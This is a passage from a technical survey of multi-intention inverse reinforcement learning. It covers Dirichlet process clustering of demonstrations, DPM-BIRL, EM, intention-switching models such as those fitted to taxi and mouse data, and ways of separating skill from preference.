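Ess-InfoGAIL's policies earned less reward in Hopper and far less in Pusher whenever $K$ was wrong. To test $K=3$ in Pusher, the researchers removed the labelled examples of three groups but kept those groups' unlabelled trajectories, which contaminated the other three clusters. When $K$ is too high, Ess-InfoGAIL has to use every cluster, including those it doesn't need.

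Setting $K$ too high does less harm with EM, because a spare cluster can copy another one, as in the 2011 puddle grid, or shrink to a share near zero.

Fitting several values of $K$ and keeping the one with the highest likelihood never favours the smaller model, because a mixture with $K+1$ clusters can reproduce any mixture with $K$ by giving two clusters the same weights. For the three walks in the previous section, two clusters fit very slightly better than one, and would do so even if one person had taken all three walks. Scoring each model on trajectories left out of the fit is fairer, but it requires a full EM run for every $K$.

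### A mixture with no fixed size

A Dirichlet process mixture puts no upper limit on the number of clusters. To see where it comes from, start with a mixture of $K$ clusters and treat the shares $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K$ as unknown. Their prior is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, with parameter $\alpha/K$ for each share. Suppose we know the clusters of all the trajectories but one, and $n_k$ of them are in cluster $k$. Averaging over the possible shares, the remaining trajectory belongs to cluster $k$ with probability

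$$\frac{n_k + \alpha/K}{N-1+\alpha}$$

As $K$ grows without limit, $\alpha/K$ vanishes, and the probabilities of the clusters already in use add up to $(N-1)/(N-1+\alpha)$. The rest is the probability of opening a new cluster:

$$P(\text{join cluster } k) = \frac{n_k}{N-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{N-1+\alpha}$$

Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process because it resembles customers who prefer crowded tables but sometimes start a new one. The number $\alpha$ is called the *concentration parameter*. With clusters of 5 and 7 trajectories and $\alpha=1$, the next trajectory joins the first with prior probability 5/13, joins the second with 7/13, and opens a new cluster with 1/13. Raising $\alpha$ to 3 raises the probability of a new cluster to 1/5.

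The data then modify these probabilities. Suppose the 5 trajectories are careful walks over five forks and the 7 are hurried ones, with dry rates of 0.8 and 0.2. A new walk with four dry branches and one wet one has a likelihood of 0.082 under the careful cluster and 0.0013 under the hurried one. For a new cluster, we average the likelihood over the reward prior. If that prior makes every dry rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average is 1/30, or 0.033. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescaling gives 0.91 for the careful cluster, 0.02 for the hurried one and 0.07 for a new one.

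Choosing $\alpha$ is a softer commitment than choosing $K$, but it still affects the answer. Before seeing what the trajectories contain, the model's expected number of clusters is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is about 3 clusters for 12 trajectories, 5 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. With $\alpha=0.1$ it is only 1.5 for 100 trajectories.

### The DPM-BIRL sampler

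Choi and Kim combined this prior with Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best one. Their method, DPM-BIRL, gives each cluster its own reward weights, with a uniform or normal prior on each weight, and uses the Boltzmann likelihood for the trajectories. DPM-BIRL can't compute the resulting distribution over clusterings and weights directly, so it draws samples with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly proposes a change and accepts it with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, it visits each combination of clustering and weights in proportion to its probability given the data.

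One round has two steps:

1. For each trajectory $\xi$, propose a cluster by drawing from the Chinese restaurant rule. If the draw opens a new cluster, draw its reward weights from the prior. Accept the move from weights $\theta$ to weights $\theta'$ with probability $\min\{1, P(\xi\mid\theta')/P(\xi\mid\theta)\}$.
2. For each cluster, propose new reward weights
$$\theta^* = \theta + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla \log f(\theta) + \tau\epsilon$$
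and accept or reject them.

The proposals already follow the prior, so the acceptance rule for clusters uses only likelihoods. If the walk with four dry branches is wrongly in the hurried cluster, the sampler accepts any proposal to move it to the careful one, but accepts the reverse move only about once in 64 attempts. Moves to a new cluster are harder to accept because its weights are drawn from the prior without using the trajectory, yet must fit it reasonably well at once. When there are many features, most such draws will fail.

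In the second step, $f(\theta)$ is the prior density of the weights times the likelihood of all the trajectories in the cluster, $\tau$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The gradient moves the weights towards better explanations, and the noise keeps the sampler exploring instead of settling on one answer. Because a proposal along the gradient is more likely than one in the opposite direction, the acceptance probability includes a correction:

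$$\min\left\{1, \frac{f(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*,\theta)}{f(\theta)\,g(\theta,\theta^*)}\right\}$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the density of proposing $y$ from $x$.

Each sample contains a complete clustering, so the number of clusters can vary between samples. A round also takes little computation, because it takes one gradient step per cluster where the 2011 algorithm solves a whole IRL problem. In an 8×8 grid with ten trajectories for each of three reward functions, DPM-BIRL converged in much less computing time than EM.

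### How clustering can do worse than no clustering

Choi and Kim's highway simulator has three lanes and three drivers. Two drivers avoid collisions and prefer high speed, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third prefers low speed and likes hitting other cars. The reward function has six features, which indicate collisions, lane and speed. The researchers generated ten data sets, each with three trajectories per driver. The ranges in the table are standard errors, and the match with the true groups is on the same scale as before.

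| Method | Average EVD | Clusters found | Match with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian fits | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | – |
| EM, $K=3$ | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.20 | 0.74 |
| EM, $K=6$ | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.10 | 0.96 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.30 | 0.97 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.99 |

EM did worst when it was given the correct $K$. It found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often merged drivers who wanted different things. Extra clusters helped, probably by making it more likely that at least one started near each driver.

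In the park example, merging trajectories can give a higher EVD than fitting each one alone. If one cluster contains three careful walks for every hurried one, its best policy is always to take the dry branch. The careful walker loses nothing, but the hurried walker loses 7 per walk, so the average EVD is 1.75. A separate fit gets the preference backwards on only about one walk in seventeen, so its average EVD is about 0.41. Separate fits make many independent errors, but most don't change the best choice, whereas a bad merger can give someone the wrong policy on every walk. More data does not correct the merger unless it also changes the clustering.

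EM with $K=6$ is not clearly worse than separate fitting, since its average of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.57. An error that large over ten data sets suggests that a few bad runs raised the average. The comparison between DPM-BIRL and separate fitting is cleaner because both are Bayesian, and there grouping the trajectories lowered EVD by about a third. The Dirichlet process may explain only part of DPM-BIRL's lead over EM, because the two methods also differ in reward prior and sampling.

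### Four ways to play Mario

The other test used an open-source simulator of the game Mario Bros. Four players tried to reach the end of each level. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the fourth player, "speedy Gonzales", avoided both. Each player supplied three trajectories. Eight features recorded events such as collecting a coin, killing an enemy or taking damage. The game has too many states for a full model of the environment, so Choi and Kim replaced the usual reward update with relative entropy IRL, which needs only a simulator.

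| Player | DPM-BIRL | EM, $K=4$ | EM, $K=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A, A, A | A, A, A | A, A, A |
| Coin collector | A, B, B | A, A, B | A, B, B |
| Enemy killer | C, C, D | B, B, A | C, C, A |
| Speedy Gonzales | E, E, E | C, C, C | C, C, C |

Each letter is the cluster of one trajectory. EM found three clusters with either setting, even after 100 restarts. Choi and Kim count one error for DPM-BIRL, which put a trajectory from the coin collector in the expert's cluster. But DPM-BIRL also found five clusters for four players, because it split the enemy killer's trajectories into two clusters. The reward functions for those two clusters both have a weight of 1.00 on killing enemies, and their weights on coins are −1.00 and −0.42. Policies for the two reward functions collected an average of 7.6 and 7.9 coins on 20 random levels, so the difference in weights hardly affected coin collecting.

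The learned reward functions otherwise fit the players' descriptions. For example, the coin collector's cluster has weights of 1.00 on coins and −0.81 on killing enemies, and its policy collected 21.6 coins per level. The experiment used only 12 trajectories and a single data set, so it illustrates the method more than it measures how well the method works.

### Three later designs

DPM-BIRL assigns each trajectory to one cluster at a time and explores reward weights by random sampling. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* keeps the rule for opening clusters but changes both choices. It gives each trajectory a probability for every existing cluster and for a new one with random reward weights. It then resamples from these probabilities, which removes clusters with very little support, and takes one gradient step of maximum entropy IRL for each remaining cluster.

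In an 8×8 grid with three reward functions, this method took an average of 7 rounds to find the right number of clusters, compared with 13 for DPM-BIRL. This was an odd test of clustering, because there was only one trajectory per reward function and each trajectory belonged in its own cluster. A more demanding test used a simulated road with 25 aggressive and 25 evasive trajectories. The method started with many clusters and reduced them to two in fewer than 20 rounds, while EM with the correct $K=2$ often put everything in one cluster. The researchers attribute the difference to the new clusters that the Dirichlet process opens early on, which help the algorithm leave poor solutions.

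In a more realistic car simulator with the same two driving styles, the method found five clusters, containing 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 trajectories. The two largest matched the two styles. The researchers attribute the other ten trajectories to inconsistent behaviour by the heuristic controller that drove the cars, and they count being able to set such trajectories aside as an advantage. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on knowing how the data were generated. With real drivers, a cluster of five could equally reflect a rare intention.

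Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, replace the alternation between clustering and reward learning with a single optimization problem. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. They look for clusters that maximize

$$\sum_{d} H(P_d) - H(\rho)$$

where $H$ is entropy, $P_d$ is the distribution over trajectories in cluster $d$ and $\rho$ contains the clusters' shares. The trajectories in each cluster must also match the features of the demonstrations assigned to it. The left-hand term is the usual maximum entropy objective, which assumes no more about behaviour than the features require. The right-hand term penalizes evenly spread shares and so favours few clusters. For instance, $H(\rho)$ is 0.69 for two equal clusters, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0 for one cluster.

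Arora and colleagues also had a reason to avoid the Boltzmann policy, which computes the probability of each choice separately. This makes the probability of a whole trajectory depend on how many choices it passes through. Maximum entropy IRL avoids this bias by scoring whole trajectories.

The test was onion sorting, based on a visit to a farm's processing line. Workers there either picked up and inspected each onion or rolled several at once to see more of their surface. Rolling is faster but less accurate. A simulated robot arm demonstrated both techniques, and the algorithms had to learn a reward function for each. Precision is the percentage of onions in the bin that were blemished, and recall is the percentage of blemished onions that reached the bin.

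| Source of the behaviour | Inspecting: precision / recall | Rolling: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100 / 33 | 66 / 66 |
| Arora and colleagues | 100 / 25 | 60 / 50 |
| DPM-BIRL | 100 / 17 | 50 / 42 |
| EM | 75 / 25 | 56 / 42 |

The new method's scores come closest to the demonstrator's, but they are based on only 12 blemished onions. Its lead over DPM-BIRL in recall is one onion for each technique. Arora and colleagues also found that the new method's learning error was consistently lower than DPM-BIRL's, and very low with 64 trajectories. In most runs the new method found both clusters, but in a few it found only one. The penalty on $H(\rho)$ favours fewer clusters.

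*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changes the reward function. A neural network with five hidden layers converts the measured features of a state into new features that all the intentions share, and each intention has its own linear weights on them. Sampling all the network's parameters would be too slow, so the method samples only the cluster labels and trains the network by gradient steps. It can sample a label in two ways. The first computes a trajectory's probability under every existing cluster and a new one, and draws the label from these probabilities. The other follows DPM-BIRL, which proposes a label from the prior and uses the likelihood ratio to decide whether to accept it. The first way takes longer per round but needs fewer rounds, and it was faster overall.

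The experiments used 32×32 grids in which reward depended on combinations of coloured objects, so a linear function of the measured features could not express it. Both versions had lower EVD than EM and DPM-BIRL on these grids. The researchers also fixed the number of clusters at 2 or 5 while varying the true number from one to six, with 16 demonstrations per reward function. Performance worsened when the fixed number was too low or too high, and the versions that inferred the number were less sensitive to changes in the true number.

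These versions still depended on $\alpha$. With three true intentions, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values gave fewer clusters, higher values gave more, and both raised EVD. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, by contrast, reports similar results for any $\alpha$ from 3 to 10. On the simulated road, its method ended with two clusters, although at $\alpha=3$ the prior alone would give about nine for 50 trajectories, so the data must have been clear enough to override the prior. The prior may have mattered more in the neural study because the grid trajectories there were only eight steps long.

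### Can the data reveal the number of intentions?

Choi and Kim write that their model can learn an appropriate number of reward functions from the data. One might expect that number to approach the truth as trajectories accumulate. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that in general it does not. (The Pitman-Yor process is a generalization of the Dirichlet process.) They separate *components*, the sources in the true mixture, from *clusters*, the groups that the model finds in the data. A Dirichlet process mixture always has infinitely many components, so only the number of clusters, $T_n$ for $n$ data points, could estimate the true number $t$. Their theorem says that, with probability 1,

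$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} P(T_n = t \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) < 1$$

However much data arrives, the model never becomes permanently confident in the right answer. The theorem has two conditions:

- The prior must not penalize small clusters too heavily. Moving one point out of a cluster of size $a$ into a cluster of its own may divide the prior probability by at most a constant times $a$. Adding a cluster may otherwise cost at most a constant factor. Dirichlet processes with a fixed $\alpha$ satisfy this for every $t$.
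- However one divides the data into $t$ clusters, there must be a fixed fraction of points that can each have their own cluster without lowering the probability of the data by more than a constant factor.

Miller and Harrison show that the condition on the data holds whenever there are finitely many possible observations and the model gives each a positive probability. Trajectories of a fixed length with discrete states and actions meet this requirement under the Boltzmann model, which gives every action a positive probability. In such environments, the theorem therefore applies to DPM-BIRL with a fixed $\alpha$ and a normal prior on the weights.

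To see how the extra clusters arise, suppose that one careful walker took all $n$ walks in the park. Moving a particular walk from the single cluster into its own cluster multiplies the prior probability by $\alpha/(n-1)$. This factor becomes tiny as $n$ grows, but any of the $n$ walks could be split off, so together these splits have about $\alpha$ times the prior probability of the single cluster.

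The likelihood doesn't remove the extra clusters. Splitting off a walk replaces its probability under the careful intention with its average probability under the reward prior. With the prior used earlier, this multiplies the likelihood by 0.41 for a walk with four dry branches, but by 26 for an unlucky walk with only one. This factor averages exactly 1 over careful walks. So with $\alpha=1$, once the careful walker has taken enough walks, the odds of two clusters against one stay at least about even. Splitting off pairs of walks adds $\alpha/2$ to the odds, triples add $\alpha/3$, and so on. This sum grows without limit as the number of walks increases, so the probability of one cluster, the correct answer, falls to zero.

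Miller and Harrison (2013) proved the same extreme failure for data from a single normal distribution in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*. Other mixtures may behave differently, since the general theorem shows only that the probability of the true number does not approach 1. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that the estimate could in principle settle on a wrong number or grow forever, and cites a proof of unlimited growth for some priors.

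A model with the wrong number of clusters can still be useful. When Miller and Harrison simulated a mixture of four normal distributions, a typical sample had four large clusters and two tiny ones. They attribute the inconsistency to misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures, which are very good at estimating the overall distribution of the data. In IRL, the reward functions of the large clusters may thus still be accurate. The five clusters in the car simulator show a similar pattern, but 50 trajectories are too few to tell whether the small clusters are a consequence of the theorem or of unusual driving.

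### Proposed remedies

Users often delete tiny clusters before counting. In the car simulator, dropping every cluster with five or fewer trajectories would leave the expected two. Miller and Harrison left open whether any rule of this kind gives the right number as data accumulate. Such a rule may also delete a rare intention.

One recommended approach is to put a prior on the number of components, which makes the model a finite mixture of unknown size. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* says that this approach finds the true number if the component distributions are continuous and the mixture is identifiable, meaning that no other set of components gives the same distribution. Recorded choices are discrete, so this version of the result does not cover them directly.

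Identifiability can also fail when trajectories are short. With five forks, only the number of dry branches in a walk gives information about the walker's dry rate. The frequencies of the six possible counts add up to 1, which leaves five independent numbers. A mixture of three intentions has five unknowns (three dry rates and two shares), and a mixture of four has seven. Any population with four intentions therefore produces exactly the same distribution of walks as some population with three. No method can detect more than three intentions in this park without longer walks or other information, such as which walks belong to the same person.

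Another remedy is to keep the Dirichlet process but infer $\alpha$ from the data. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) shows that a suitable prior on $\alpha$ restores consistency for a class of finite mixtures, although Miller and Harrison had suspected that the number of clusters could still be wrong. The park calculation suggests why this could work, because the extra clusters have a weight proportional to $\alpha$, and a large data set with few clusters is evidence that $\alpha$ is small. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalizes the negative theorem, so switching to a different nonparametric prior does not necessarily solve the problem.

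All these guarantees assume that the model of each component is correct. Miller and Harrison warn that if it is incorrect, even a prior on the number of components is likely to give badly wrong estimates. Suppose a careful walker's dry rate drifts from 0.7 to 0.9 over a year. No single Boltzmann policy fits all the walks from that year, so given enough data, a consistent method would add clusters to describe the drift.

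### Counting behaviours before learning rewards

The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, from 2026, still fixes the number of intentions in advance and describes the nonparametric Bayesian alternatives as scaling poorly. Mone and colleagues, also in 2026, avoid both approaches by estimating the number before any IRL. Their method, CoMI-IRL, connects each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in the space its neural network has learned. If the resulting graph falls into separate pieces, each piece becomes a cluster. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for groups with many connections inside them and few between them. The researchers choose the settings whose clusters change least as the resolution of the search varies.

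The result depends heavily on the learned space. The same kind of graph clustering on the original trajectories matched the true groups perfectly in Pusher and Hopper but scored only 0.01 on Reacher, a robot arm that reaches for targets. In the learned space it did far better on Reacher, although it found 12 clusters where the researchers had trained six expert policies. Each of the six groups had split in two by the direction the elbow bent.

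The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance from the fingertip to the target, not on the elbow position. But the reward functions learned from the 12 clusters penalized the elbow position not used in their own cluster. Their average distance from the true reward was 0.71, where 0 means equivalent, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct $K=6$. Taking the higher of the two rewards in each pair of clusters with the same goal reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which clusters share a goal.

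## When a cluster does not correspond to one intention

Reading a cluster as an intention assumes that each trajectory has exactly one intention behind it and that people who behave alike want the same thing. Both assumptions can fail, because a person can change aims midway and two different intentions can lead to the same actions. People who want the same thing can also act differently because they differ in skill, habits or beliefs.

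### Overlapping demonstrations

Drivers heading for three different towns may follow the same road to the first exit. Until then, nothing they do shows where they are going. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) calls a state-action pair that belongs to more than one intention a *shared pair*.

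Shared pairs do little harm when EM sorts whole trajectories. If the drivers all behave the same way on the shared road, that stretch multiplies the likelihood by the same factor under each intention. The factor cancels out of the responsibilities, so only the choices after the exit distinguish the intentions. A trajectory is harder to assign when its choices, taken together, favour neither intention. In a park with four forks, a walk with two dry branches and two wet ones has likelihood 0.0256 under both the careful intention and the hurried one. With equal shares, EM correctly gives each cluster a responsibility of 0.5, but a data set full of such walks provides little information for separating the clusters.

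Overlap is harder for methods that classify single state-action pairs. InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, two equivalent methods from 2017, extend generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, one neural network (the discriminator) learns to tell recorded behaviour from generated behaviour, and a policy earns reward for fooling it. The 2017 methods also give the policy an intention $i$ to act out, and pay it a bonus if a third network can guess that intention from its behaviour:

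$$R(s,a) = -\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big) + \lambda \log P(i \mid s,a)$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the pair came from the recordings, $P$ is the third network's probability for the right intention, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. On a road that $m$ intentions share, the best possible guess gives $P = 1/m$, so even perfect imitation loses $\lambda \log m$. With three towns the loss is $1.10\lambda$ at every step. The policy can reduce this loss by driving in a way that makes the intention easier to recognize but is less like the recordings.

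Bighashdel and colleagues drop the bonus and give each intention its own discriminator. Their algorithm, EM-GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to guess the intention behind generated pairs, for which the right answer is known. Then use it to compute responsibilities for the recorded pairs.
2. Train each intention's discriminator to tell the recorded pairs, weighted by responsibility, from the pairs its own policy generated.
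3. Train each policy by reinforcement learning to fool its own discriminator.

Training classifiers also avoids the sum over all possible states and actions that ordinary EM needs to turn rewards into probabilities. A robot with many joints and no model of its environment cannot compute that sum. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that sharing a pair among any number of intentions has no disadvantage under EM-GAIL at the global optimum, but they do not prove that training reaches that optimum.

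The algorithm was tested on simulated robots. The scores below are the percentages of recorded pairs that each method matched to the right intention. The Gaussian mixture is a standard clustering method that ignores rewards.

| Task | Intentions | Gaussian mixture | InfoGAIL | EM-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 82.5 | 89.1 | 97.3 |
| Hopper | 3 | 81.6 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| Half Cheetah | 3 | 68.3 | 79.5 | 96.5 |
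| Reacher | 2 | 88.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Reacher | 4 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 96.8 |

InfoGAIL did well with two targets in Reacher and badly with four. I doubt true overlap explains much of this, because overlap was measured by how badly a Gaussian mixture separates the data.

No method can correctly label more than half of the pairs that two intentions share equally, so an accuracy of 96.8% means that such pairs make up at most about 6% of the four-target data. A simpler driving simulation varied the overlap directly by adjusting the distance between two destinations. InfoGAIL performed about as well as EM-GAIL until the two paths nearly coincided, and then InfoGAIL's policies got worse.

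All the experts in these tests were simulated agents trained on known reward functions, and the algorithms received the correct number of intentions. EM-GAIL is also better suited to copying behaviour than to explaining it. At its optimum, each discriminator outputs one half for every imitated state-action pair, so every pair earns the same reward, and the reward function no longer shows which actions the expert preferred.

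### Changing aims midway

Suppose a walker takes three dry branches, checks the time, and then takes two wet ones. EM on whole trajectories computes a likelihood of 0.0205 for the walk under the careful intention and 0.0051 under the hurried one. If the two clusters have equal shares, it assigns the entire walk to the careful cluster with 80% probability. The two wet branches then lower that cluster's estimated preference for dry shoes.

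*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets the reward function change at any step, with a probability that depends on the current reward function and state. EM estimates these probabilities along with the reward weights. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for inferring hidden sequences, then finds the most probable division of each trajectory into segments. If the probability of changing is zero everywhere, the method becomes the 2011 EM algorithm.

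In the park, switching after the third fork makes the five choices 16 times as probable as staying careful throughout does. But a switch is improbable, so the best division of the walk depends on how often walkers change their minds. If they do so between forks with probability $p$, the switch is the better explanation when $p/(1-p)$ exceeds 1/16, or when $p$ is above about 6%.

The probability of switching can depend on features of the state, so the method can predict switching in places that no demonstrator visited. In one simulated grid, an expert heading for a goal turned back at barriers with probability 0.27 and almost never elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed a particular barrier, and the method still predicted switching there accurately.

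The real data were GPS traces of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. With two reward functions, the method found one that favours driving straight to the destination and one that favours a detour along particular roads. Drivers on the direct route rarely switched, while those on the detour tended to keep to it at low speed and switch at high speed. EM clustering found two versions of the direct route and missed the detour.

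The switching model also had a higher log-likelihood, but the detour is more interesting evidence. The log-likelihood covers all 59 trajectories, including those used for fitting, and a model that contains EM clustering as a special case can always fit the training data at least as well if the search for its parameters succeeds.

Even the detour does not show that drivers changed their aims. The model uses speed only to determine switching, while the rewards depend on the road and the distance to the destination. A driver who always wanted to avoid slow traffic would therefore be modelled as someone whose intention changed with the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single reward function cannot replace the switching model here, because drivers learn the speed on a road only when they reach it and cannot plan with it. That is a good reason to compute policies their way, but it does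 not establish what the drivers wanted.

### A hidden chain of intentions

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, which introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning, models switching between intentions as a Markov chain. The probability $\Lambda_{jk}$ of moving from intention $j$ to intention $k$ is the same in every state. Because only the choices are observed and the intentions are hidden, this is a hidden Markov model.

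To compute responsibilities for each step, the algorithm passes through the trajectory in both directions. The forward pass computes $A_t(k)$, the joint probability of the choices up to step $t$ and of having intention $k$ at that step:

$$A_t(k) = \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_j A_{t-1}(j)\, \Lambda_{jk}$$

The backward pass computes $B_t(k)$, the probability of all later choices given intention $k$ at step $t$. The responsibility is the product $A_t(k)B_t(k)$, rescaled to sum to 1 across the intentions. For the walk with three dry branches and two wet ones, and a 10% chance of switching between forks, the careful intention's responsibilities are 0.91, 0.90, 0.80, 0.36 and 0.26. The third is lower than the first because the wet branches that follow make an early switch more plausible.

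As in the park example, the reward step inverts the Boltzmann formula to get the differences between action values from the observed choice frequencies. It then solves linear equations to convert these differences into rewards. A version that learns from samples does not need the transition probabilities.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* tests the method on the maze data that the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) later used, and on a second group of mice that had free access to water. The researchers chose two intentions for each group using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. For the thirsty mice, one intention led to the water and the other led back to the entrance, and the researchers named them "thirsty" and "tired". They named the other group's intentions "exploring"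 and "tired".

PRISM uses the name "home" for the reward function that leads a mouse to the entrance. This name, like the others, is the researchers' interpretation. A mouse may return to the entrance because it is tired or because it feels safer there, and the reward function is the same either way.

The mouse data also bear on whether aims change abruptly or gradually. Dynamic IRL, the main alternative to hierarchical inverse Q-learning, lets the reward weights drift smoothly over time, and it predicted the mice's choices less well. The researchers conclude that a step function describes the changes better. But the two methods also solve the underlying IRL problem differently, and in a simulated grid hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted better even with a single intention. Some of its advantage on the mouse data may therefore not come from modelling switches.

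### How much switching to allow

A model that can change its reward function at every step can explain any behaviour. It could treat each dry branch as a careful walker's choice and each wet one as a hurried walker's, and never count a choice as a mistake. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by looking for the reward functions that explain the behaviour with the fewest switches, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them. This keeps the explanation simple, but it will not fit people who often change their minds.

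*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets past decisions influence both the switching and the rewards, and reports better results on animal data than models without such memory. This memory enlarges the state space. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* notes that remembering two positions in the 127-node maze already requires 16,129 states. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models behaviour using reusable patterns whose weights vary over time, and recovers a reward function for each moment from those weights. Its reward calculation is tractable only for discrete states, so the paper checks the recovered rewards in discrete experiments.

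PRISM's largest test used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people remotely operate a robot arm. The method converted camera images into 2,048 discrete states and movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, it divided the recordings into segments of approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. These segments were consistent across objects and settings.

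Held-out log-likelihood kept improving as the researchers added intentions, from −1.81 with two to −0.82 with six. They still reported four, because with five or more the segments became very short and the new groups captured small adjustments of the gripper. Whether even these four are separate intentions is debatable. Someone who moves a pot to the stove presumably wants it on the stove throughout, and grasping and carrying are stages of that one aim.

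### The same reward function, different behaviour

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning gave a clearer case of this on another task. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed once a mouse was choosing well. Over 64 sessions, the method found three intentions:

- "Exploitation" repeats a successful choice and switches after a failure. It was correct 86% of the time.
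- "Disengaged" repeats a successful choice but picks at random after a failure, and was correct 64% of the time.
- "Exploration" usually switches whatever happened, and was correct 56% of the time.

The mice may well have wanted water in all three cases, and the researchers describe the three policies as strategies. Because the states in this model include the last three choices and their outcomes, a reward function can assign value to a habit, such as switching after a failure, and the method cannot distinguish such a habit from an aim.

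Differences in skill cause a similar confusion. When dryness is the only preference on show, a noisy walker looks just like one who cares less, but a second preference can sometimes separate the two. Suppose some forks in the park offer a choice between dry and wet paths and others a choice between quiet and noisy ones. Three walkers differ as follows, and EM fits each of them with $\beta$ fixed at 1:

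| Walker | True $\beta$ | True weights (dry, quiet) | Takes dry path | Takes quiet path | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | 1.4, 0.7 | 80% | 67% | 1.4, 0.7 |
| Distracted | 0.5 | 1.4, 0.7 | 67% | 59% | 0.7, 0.35 |
| Indifferent to puddles by comparison | 1 | 0.7, 0.7 | 67% | 67% | 0.7, 0.7 |

The distracted walker wants the same things as the reliable one, but with enough data EM would put them in different clusters and estimate rewards half as large for the distracted walker, while the EVD would still be zero.

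Noise shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1. A real difference in taste usually changes the ratio, as it does for the third walker. If two clusters have proportional weights, the difference between them may therefore come from skill. This check needs around 150 choices to distinguish 59% from 67% at the quiet forks, and it can't distinguish a distracted person from one who cares half as much about everything, because the two behave exactly alike.

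Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model both kinds of difference. Person $i$ acts on the reward weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the true goal and $\epsilon_i$ is that person's bias, and chooses with reliability $\beta_i$. The behaviour depends only on the product

$$u_i = \beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$$

With $N$ people and $d$ features, the recordings can determine at most $Nd$ numbers, but the model has $Nd + N + d$ unknowns. Beliaev and Pedarsani accordingly prove that the true $\theta$ maximizes the likelihood but that other values do too. Their method also needs to know who gave each demonstration. It assumes that everyone's reward function is a distortion of one true goal, so it would treat a hurried walker as a careful walker with a large bias.

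Outside information about skill can narrow the possibilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) assumes one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones who share the same reward function, with a known limit on how much reward each weaker one loses. Suppose a walker takes the wet path a third of the time, and we know that these mistakes lose at most 2.5 in reward over five forks. The walker makes about 1.7 mistakes on average over the five forks, so the weight on dryness cannot exceed about 1.5. Someone has to supply the limit of 2.5, because it cannot be worked out from the recordings alone.

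A walker's beliefs can mislead the clustering in the same way as skill. A careful walker who wrongly thinks that the long branch has flooded will take the short one and look hurried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats beliefs as something to infer alongside preferences, and notes that the features inevitably miss some of what a demonstrator cared about. EM as described so far assumes that every walker knows the true transition probabilities, so it has to attribute behaviour caused by a false belief to a different reward function.

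Starting points should affect EM less than methods that group trajectories by appearance before learning any rewards, because EM evaluates each choice given the state in which the person made it. Walkers who enter by a side gate after the third fork pass fewer branches of every kind, so with enough clusters, a method that groups by appearance may put them in a separate cluster. Mone and colleagues' method split a robot arm's trajectories by elbow position in a similar way.

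### Separating the goal from the style

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split each reward function into a shared part and a personal one:

$$R_i = R_0 + \alpha_i \tilde R_i$$

$R_0$ represents the task, such as returning the ball in table tennis, $\tilde R_i$ represents the preference for one way of doing it, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight chosen beforehand. $R_0$ and $\tilde R_i$ are both neural networks. Training penalizes large values of $\tilde R_i$, so $R_0$ tends to capture whatever the strategies have in common.

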